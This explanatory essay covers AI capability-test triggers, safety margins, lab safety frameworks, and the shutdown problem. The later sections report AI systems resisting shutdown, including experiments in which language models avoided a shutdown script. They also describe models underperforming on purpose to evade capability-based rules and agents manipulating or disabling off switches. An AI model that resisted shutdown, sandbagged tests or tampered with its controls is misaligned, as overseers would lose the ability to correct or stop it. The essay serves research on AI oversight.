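Compute is the easiest of the three to write into law, because a developer knows it in advance and can calculate it without testing the model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. But more capable models don't always take more compute to train. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model, because OpenAI had shifted its effort towards post-training. A rule that required new tests only when a training run exceeded the previous compute record would probably not have applied to GPT-5.

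The template therefore uses effective compute, which also counts improvements in method. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the compute, a run of the same size using that method has three times the effective compute. METR suggests repeating the full tests whenever effective compute has grown fourfold since the last tested model. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer that never enlarged its training runs would reach the trigger after about nine months. At the upper end of their range, a fiftyfold fall each year, it would take just over four months. At the lower end, the compute needed does not fall, and this developer would never reach the trigger. Effective compute is a better trigger than raw compute, but much harder for an outsider to verify.

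The template adds a test at least every six months, mainly to catch gains from prompts, tools and further training. Scheduling tests by time requires no estimates. Anthropic's first policy set the interval at three months. The company extended it to six in 2024 because the shorter interval had led to rushed tests, and admitted that one round had still finished three days late. The right interval depends on how fast models improve. When time horizons doubled every seven months, they could grow 1.8-fold between two six-monthly tests, and with a four-month doubling time they can grow 2.8-fold.

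A trigger based on capability depends on the model's test results. *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests* (Hillebrandt, 2023) proposes that whenever a developer changes its methods or data, it should start training with far less compute than the leading model used. If the new model is already better than the leading one, a jump in capability is coming and the developer can stop early. Otherwise training continues, with automatic tests at ever shorter intervals, and stops if scores rise abruptly.

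This would produce some false alarms, because an all-or-nothing score can rise abruptly while the underlying skill improves steadily. Hillebrandt also concedes that a model may look worse than its predecessor early in training and overtake it later. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers already track scores that take little compute during training in this way. An unexpectedly low score can also justify a closer look, since the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

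None of the three triggers covers the gaps left by the others, so it makes sense to test at whichever comes first. METR's template does this with the compute and time triggers once a model has failed the first stage.

### Working out the margin

A developer also needs to know how much time remains before a model reaches the threshold. If the threshold is a time horizon of T hours, the current horizon is h hours and horizons double every d months, then

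months left = d × log₂(T / h)

Suppose the threshold is 32 hours, the measured horizon is 8 hours and the doubling time is four months. The horizon would reach the threshold after two doublings, or eight months. The table shows how two ordinary errors use up this margin.

| Assumption | Horizon | Doublings left | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measurement is right | 8 hours | 2 | 8 |
| The true horizon is twice the measured one | 16 hours | 1 | 4 |
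| Better elicitation then doubles it again | 32 hours | 0 | 0 |

The measurement could also be too high. If the true horizon is 4 hours, the developer has twelve months. But elicitation gains can only shorten the time left, and a developer that counts on the measurement being too high will be late about half the time.

Suppose also that safeguards take four months to build and the developer tests every four months. A model may pass the alert level just after a test, so the horizon can double twice more in the eight months before the safeguards are ready. Allowing for this and both errors in the table, the developer has to start building them when the measured horizon reaches 32/16, or 2 hours. Monthly tests would raise this alert level to 3.4 hours, and a seven-month doubling time, with tests still every four months, would raise it to 3.6 hours.

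With an alert level so far below the threshold, a developer will often start work earlier than necessary, which is a real drawback. The developer can reduce this problem by measuring more accurately or by building the slowest safeguards in advance.

For the strongest models, the uncertainty in a single measurement can exceed the time between tests. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, and the upper end of its uncertainty interval was 55 hours. Going from 16 to 55 hours takes 1.8 doublings, or about seven months of growth if the horizon doubles every four months. If the threshold were 32 hours, a model at 16 hours would be four months of growth short of it, while a model at 55 hours would already be three months of growth past it.

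Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a safety margin of six times the effective compute between a tested model and the threshold. A year later, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this margin, and that its techniques couldn't give confident predictions of that kind. It replaced the number with informal estimates of how further training would change the results. The decision is understandable, since even the fine-tuning method of Snell and colleagues has forecast new abilities only over about a fourfold increase in compute. But without a number, it is harder for outsiders to tell whether a margin was too thin.

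### What current rules require

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have adopted frameworks similar to the one Anthropic introduced in 2023, and these have influenced laws in California, New York and the EU. Companies revise them often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Rules | Thresholds | Forecasts and margins | Retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI in a position to commit serious sabotage, one for automated research | The research threshold counts expected as well as observed progress | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for much more capable models |
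| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release at High, and already during development at Critical | Automated tests of new frontier models, with deeper tests to check the results |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Critical capability levels in several fields | Alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level | Regular tests of the most powerful models |
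| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) | Risk tiers that each company defines for itself | An estimate of when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far, and a safety margin | Lighter tests at trigger points set in advance, and a new report at least every six months for the most capable models |

The EU code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It doesn't set common risk tiers, so two companies could assign the same model to different tiers.

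Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer lists in advance the tests that determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company found that fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the real level of concern justified. It must instead set out the evidence and argue from it in its Risk Reports. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses much greater risks from sabotage or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Because the 30 days start at that determination, a slow internal assessment can delay publication without breaking the rule.

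OpenAI's thresholds show how little time there can be between two levels. In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model in that field. The actual gap may have been shorter than seven months, because OpenAI applied the High level as a precaution, without firm evidence that the model had reached it. A company that began work on safeguards for Critical only after reaching High would have had to finish within those months. If it tested every six months, it would have run only one test in that time.

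### A threshold crossed by forecast

In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met its threshold for automated research, though not because of any model it had released. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest pace that Anthropic sustained over three or more generations of models without much help from AI. Anthropic can count a pace it expects as well as one it has observed, and automation of research only has to be a plausible cause of much of the increase.

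Doubling the rate is a demanding standard. If compute and methods each normally improve threefold in a year, effective compute grows ninefold, and doubling that rate would mean 81-fold growth in a year. In July Anthropic also clarified that AI's contribution doesn't count towards the threshold if other factors cancel it out, because the overall trend might then continue instead of accelerating.

The evidence came partly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main figure, which is that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.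 The threshold of 2 is well inside the interval, so the measurement can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. A developer that waits for the best estimate to reach 2 would not act yet, but one that acts unless it can rule out a doubling would already have started.

Staff using the strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. The rough rule applied earlier to Claude Mythos Preview was that a fortyfold productivity gain doubles the pace of progress, so a twelvefold gain would speed it up by about 60%. That fits METR's conclusion, but the productivity figure comes from informal polls and interviews. Outsiders can't check much of the other evidence either, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster.

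*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. Anthropic agreed in a financial filing on 10 November, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It explained that it had based this judgement on its overall progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic stated that this model had not met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain.

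The two statements are compatible, and safety margins exist so that companies can act on forecasts. But the statements show an ambiguity in the policy. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses the research threshold. It is unclear whether this duty already applies if the company has met the threshold but none of its models has.

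### Tripwires and limit evaluations

A threshold is useful only if it marks a real danger and somebody can test for it. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) calls an ability that should trigger costly precautions a "tripwire" and sets out how to choose one. The ability must have a plausible route to very great damage, such as a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. The precautions should be difficult enough to need preparation, since a developer can adopt easy ones straight away. The ability should also be one that might arrive soon.

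Karnofsky's six candidates cover basic and advanced chemical or biological weapons, broad cyber operations, finding software flaws, persuasion, and AI research. For persuasion, he suggests measuring cost-effectiveness, such as votes changed per dollar, and comparing AI with the best existing campaigns. He is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so he is not a neutral judge of what companies should have to do.

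Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a limit evaluation, the hardest relevant test that anyone could practically run within about a year. For basic biological weapons, people without deep expertise would attempt a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making the weapon, with the model advising them. An American weapons laboratory ran a similar test in the 1960s, when it asked newly qualified physicists to design a nuclear bomb without classified information. A model that does well may still lack the dangerous ability in the real world, but no harder practical test remains to show this, so Karnofsky thinks the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has the ability.

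A limit evaluation is also useful before anyone runs it, because a developer can design a cheaper test around a skill that the full task requires. A model that fails the cheaper test should also fail the full one, unless the skill turns out not to be necessary. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model that can't invent a new biological threat might still help someone build one in other ways, and that an attacker could combine two models that each lack a different skill. The full trial's results may also be out of date when they arrive. If the trial takes three months and horizons double every four months, the newest models' horizons will have grown about 1.7-fold by then.

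The main objection to tripwires is that they cover only dangers somebody has already named. Karnofsky deliberately widens this gap by mostly considering abilities that at least some human experts have, which keeps his list short and concrete. An ability with no human counterpart would have no tripwire and no limit evaluation. He acknowledges that the list is incomplete and says general abilities such as planning, coordination and evading oversight might warrant their own tripwires.

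One partial answer is to treat a broad ability as a warning for many others. Karnofsky suggests using AI research this way, since it requires troubleshooting and work on long projects, skills that would also be useful elsewhere. Another partial answer, described by the Frontier Model Forum, is to test a model more fully whenever it improves by a set amount, even if it seems far from every threshold. To find unnamed dangers, that testing has to include an open-ended search, because testing longer for the listed dangers would find only those. The burden of proof in METR's template doesn't solve the problem either, since no developer can produce evidence that a model lacks an ability nobody has described.

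## Comparing a capability measure with a shutdown mechanism

When a model crosses a capability threshold, the most drastic precaution is to switch it off. A shutdown mechanism consists of the means people use to stop a running system and whatever keeps the system from preventing the shutdown. For a simple system, one is far easier to build and check than a measure of general capability, but this advantage shrinks once a system can foresee its own shutdown.

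### The two as engineering tasks

| Question | Stopping a simple system | Measuring general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Can engineers state the goal exactly? | Yes. The system's processes end within a set time | No. Reasonable definitions can rank the same systems differently |
| Is there a pass-or-fail test? | Yes. Give the command and check | Only for a single task or threshold |
| Is there a true value to check against? | Yes. Instruments show whether the processors are still working | No |
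| Does a result on today's system carry over to a stronger one? | Yes, as long as the system can't interfere | Partly. Tests saturate, and new abilities may fall outside them |

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, suggest defining shutdown as the point at which a system's use of computing power falls below a threshold. Engineers who disagree about whether a system has stopped can then settle the question by measuring that use. They can also repeat the test, and if the system stops in all 300 trials, the 3/n bound puts its failure rate under those conditions below about 1%.

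General capability has no agreed unit and no true value. When refitting the ECI changes the score of a model that hasn't changed, nothing outside the index can show which score is more accurate. Someone with two thermometers that disagree can test both in melting ice, whose temperature is known, but an evaluator can only check whether the index agrees with other measures, such as time horizons, which have errors of their own.

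Cutting the power stops any program, however capable. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's notes on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes a reviewer, Brian Clegg, who thought people could shut down the power station supplying an AI if necessary. But a shutdown works only if people decide on it in time and can still reach the switch, and if no copies are running elsewhere.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) agree in *Corrigibility* that it is easy to make a simple agent stop when a button is pressed. Problems arise when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, manipulating its programmers or building other agents without a button. Three hundred successful shutdown trials on a system that can't plan such things are therefore little evidence that shutdown will work on a system that can.

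### The incentive to avoid being switched off

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine that has to fetch coffee. It will fail if somebody switches it off on the way, so staying on becomes part of the task, even though nobody programmed it to value its survival. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal.

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it. They studied shutdown as the simplest case. Their agent has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and it chooses the action with the highest expected number. They looked for a utility function that would make the agent:

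- shut down when someone presses the button;
- have no incentive to prevent the press;
- have no incentive to cause the press;
- build other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands;
- otherwise do its normal job as well as possible.

An obvious approach is to reward the agent for shutting down after the shutdown button is pressed. Suppose the agent expects 100 points if it keeps running and s points if it shuts down on command, and people have a 50% chance of pressing the button. The agent can also block the button or press it itself, losing 1 point either way.

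| Reward for shutdown (s) | Leave the button alone | Block it | Press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90 | 99 | 79 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| 120 | 110 | 99 | 119 |

The agent leaves the button alone only if s is between 98 and 102. If interfering cost 0.1 points instead of 1, the range would shrink to between 99.8 and 100.2. The right reward also changes whenever the agent's prospects change. For example, an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins a lottery has more to gain from staying on.

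*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced a method of the same name, which adjusts the reward so that it always equals what the agent would expect to gain if the shutdown button were not pressed. Soares and colleagues analysed a version of this method and found two serious faults.

One problem with the shutdown mechanism is that it can give the agent an incentive to press the button after bad news. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a fair coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5 points. But it could build a device that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the expected gain without a press would be 10. The reward for shutdown, which matches that gain, would also rise to 10. The agent would therefore expect 10 points instead of 5 by building the device.

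The other fault affects what the agent builds. If it writes software for construction machinery, it won't sacrifice even slight performance at its normal job to make the machinery obey shutdown commands. The adjustment compensates it for any loss from shutdown, so it has no reason to avoid that loss.

The meaning of "shut down" is unclear for a system that runs construction machinery. Stopping the machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but dismantling the unfinished building safely could require parts of the system to run for days. Soares and colleagues found no utility function that met all five of their requirements.

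### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models a robot that tries to benefit a human but doesn't know exactly what the human values. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who never errs would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring to the human is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Keeping the off switch working is therefore worth 4 points more than acting at once, because the human's decision provides information about whether the action is good.

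If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 10e. At an error rate of 20% this is 4, and at 40% it is 2, the same as acting at once. Above 40%, the robot does better by bypassing the human.

The break-even point depends on how sure the robot is. If it gives the action a 95% chance of being good, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10e, so bypassing the human is better if the human error rate is above 5%. In this example, deferring is better only when the human errs less often than the robot would by acting. A more capable robot may make fewer errors, and an overconfident one will only expect to, but both have less reason to keep the switch.

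A machine is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds communication to their model and finds that a robot without uncertainty will disable its off switch when the human is not fully rational.

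Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then choose its actions badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this effect grows with the number of actions available. Their model also assumes that the robot can learn about the human's wishes only from whether the human presses the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

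Soares and colleagues had already raised the deeper objection that the programmers may be wrong about how the agent should learn what people want. Suppose they tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it uncertain about what satisfies them. The agent might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist when people try to stop it from drugging them, because it is uncertain about which drug to use but not about the goal.

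Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) addresses a separate problem, how interruptions affect learning. If people repeatedly stop a warehouse robot near a certain door, it may learn to avoid the door because it receives less reward there. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' summary of the result, some learning methods avoid this distortion if interruptions are suitably limited. These "off-policy" methods can learn the best behaviour from experience of behaving differently, so the robot learns the behaviour it would have learned without interruptions. However, they don't give a capable agent a reason to keep its off switch.

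### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley worked out when an agent will interfere with its shutdown button. Thorstad (2026) explains Thornley's first theorem in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. An agent that leaves the button alone must therefore lack a preference between the two outcomes.

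The theorem rests on six assumptions. Five are familiar from decision theory, such as the assumption that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The sixth is that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it interfered with the button to reach them.

Thorstad argues that this leaves out the request to shut down. An urgent request is evidence that continuing would be dangerous, and an agent that respects people's wishes might also be unwilling to disobey. He is right that the theorem alone doesn't show that capable systems will resist shutdown in a catastrophe. But his argument works only if the system cares enough about people's wishes or welfare, and developers most need a shutdown mechanism when they can't be sure that it does.

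*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* explains why ordinary utility functions don't help. Suppose A1 and A2 are outcomes in which nobody presses the button, with A2 better than A1, and B is an outcome in which somebody does. To be useful, an agent should try to get A2 instead of A1, but to be safe, it should not try to swap either of them for B, or B for either of them. If A1 is worth 5 points and A2 is worth 8, B would have to be worth both 5 and 8, which is impossible because a utility function gives each outcome only one value.

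The agent therefore needs incomplete preferences, meaning it neither prefers one outcome to the other nor values them equally. In a comment under the essay, Thornley says he makes a similar point with his second theorem.

Incomplete preferences can still allow manipulation. Suppose people would press the button in 50 out of 100 cases, and 20 of the other 50 would end in A1. The agent could press the button itself in 10 of those 20 cases and block 10 presses that people wanted, so that those 10 cases end in A2. There would still be 50 presses, but the agent would decide when some of them happen. Thornley proposes preventing this by training agents never to accept a result that is worse for every possible shutdown time just to change when shutdown happens.

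Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained small agents in simple grid worlds to prefer one outcome to another only when they run for the same length of time in both. The agents learned to choose almost at random between short and long runs, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in each. Thorstad objects that such agents give up a lot of performance. If a short run yields one coin and a long run yields ten, an agent that picks between them at random averages 5.5, while an ordinary agent would choose the long run and get ten.

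### Evidence from language models

Whether that drawback is acceptable depends partly on how likely real systems are to resist shutdown. Thorstad reports an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown and went on to further problems between 88% and 95% of the time.

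An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others reduced its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely when the instructions also explained how to comply.

Thorstad considers this weak evidence about catastrophes, because nothing harmful was at stake, the models did only one kind of task, and the resistance that persisted despite clear instructions came mostly from one model. A wider range of tests would help, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a way to turn any recorded run of an AI agent into a shutdown test. Each trial still has a clear outcome, since the model either stops or continues. But the failure rate depends on the wording of the instructions, much as a capability score depends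 on the harness, so developers can't assume the rate will hold under new conditions without testing again.

Some researchers have tried to predict mathematically how a system will behave in new situations. Thorstad describes one attempt, in which Krakovna and Kramár assume that a system is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. For each goal that favours shutdown in a new situation, they can construct others that fit the training equally well but favour staying on. If there are enough ways to stay on, goals that favour shutdown become a tiny minority.

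Thorstad rejects the assumption, since language models clearly apply what they learn in training to new situations. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticizes earlier theorems by Turner and colleagues on related grounds, arguing that what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values is weak evidence of what the agent will do.

### Shutdown at a set level of capability

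Bostrom uses "tripwire" for a test that people run without the system's knowledge, and that shuts the system down if it crosses a boundary. The test may cover the system's behaviour, abilities or the content of its processing. Karnofsky uses the term for the dangerous abilities themselves. A summary of Bostrom's book published by the IEET, an institute for technology ethics, stresses that people must have controls in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because they may be unable to impose any afterwards.

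In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), Conitzer raises the same difficulty for any rule that shuts a system down when its general capability becomes dangerous. By the time the measurement reveals the danger, the system may be able to prevent its shutdown.

Suppose the rule applies at a measured time horizon of 32 hours, and that systems with a true horizon of 50 hours could prevent their shutdown. If the measurement is accurate, people have time to act. If the true horizon is twice the measured one, it is already 64 hours when the rule applies, which is too late. A lower threshold would help, but nobody knows at what horizon a system could resist shutdown, or whether time horizons are a good guide to that ability. A system that can foresee the rule also has a reason to score badly on purpose.

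A developer who has tested shutdown on one model needs some measure of capability to judge when a successor is different enough to need new tests. A dependable shutdown mechanism, in turn, makes measurement errors less dangerous, because people can still stop a system whose ability they underestimated, as long as they notice the problem before serious harm occurs.

### Making shutdown the system's own goal

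Goldstein and Robinson propose giving an AI system shutdown as its only final goal. Developers would make shutdown hard to reach and offer it in exchange for useful work. Conitzer also discusses a version in which shutdown is the main goal and useful work is secondary. In both versions, developers try to ensure that any dangerous ability would also let the system switch itself off. The system does the work unless it develops such an ability, in which case it shuts down and reveals what it can do.

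This reverses the incentive to hide an ability. It also avoids a problem with ordinary goals. A system told to make a thousand paperclips might keep gathering resources to be more certain it had succeeded, but a system that has shut down can't do anything more.

The fact that a system keeps running is weaker evidence about its abilities. Suppose a system is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous ability, and there is an 80% chance that training gave it the intended goal. If it doesn't shut down, there is still a 17% chance that it has the ability.

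Goldstein and Robinson note several ways training could go wrong. The system might learn to value pressing the button, and disable the button so that it can keep pressing it. It might try to shut down as many times as possible, or conclude that it has to destroy every copy of itself too. Goldstein and Robinson also concede that their proposal doesn't help much against a system that has other goals and behaves well only during tests, or one whose goals later change.

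Soares and colleagues warned that an agent with too strong a desire for shutdown might do harm to get people to switch it off. Goldstein and Robinson answer that developers can arrange for useful work to lead to shutdown faster than bad behaviour does, and can correct the arrangement after a failure. That answer is reasonable for a system that produces disturbing pictures, but less convincing for one that could do irreversible damage before anyone reacts.

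The system might also create other systems that don't seek shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to avoid this for the same reason human developers would, since a new system with a different goal could endanger its creator's plans. They acknowledge that companies may reject a system that keeps trying to switch itself off. They suggest using such systems only during development, but released systems would then lack the tripwire.

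Conitzer adds that a language model might delay shutdown because of other instructions, such as an instruction to complete every task. People might come to depend on a system that one day finds a way to shut itself down. They might also respond to a shutdown by restarting the system and making the next shutdown harder, which would defeat the purpose of the mechanism.

He sets out what would have to be true for the idea to work, describing a system by a list of separate abilities instead of a single score. Suppose a system rated 6 for programming and 6 for persuasion would be dangerous. His argument needs four assumptions:

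1. Some lower level, such as 4 and 4, is enough for a system to shut itself down.
2. Developers test a system in between, such as one at 5 and 5, before they try anything stronger.
3. That system shuts itself down immediately.
4. The developers then stop building stronger systems.

If all four hold for every dangerous combination of abilities, nobody will ever build a dangerous system. The argument only compares levels within each ability, so the units don't have to be equal. Each ability does need its own rating, because a system rated 11 and 1 has the same total as one rated 6 and 6 but may pose quite different dangers.

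The first assumption requires developers to anticipate every dangerous ability, including those nobody has yet thought to test. Conitzer notes that an incomplete list could still help if a system happened to develop a listed ability first and shut itself down before it acquired an unlisted one. The second assumption fails if capability jumps from 3 and 3 to 7 and 7 between one system and the next.
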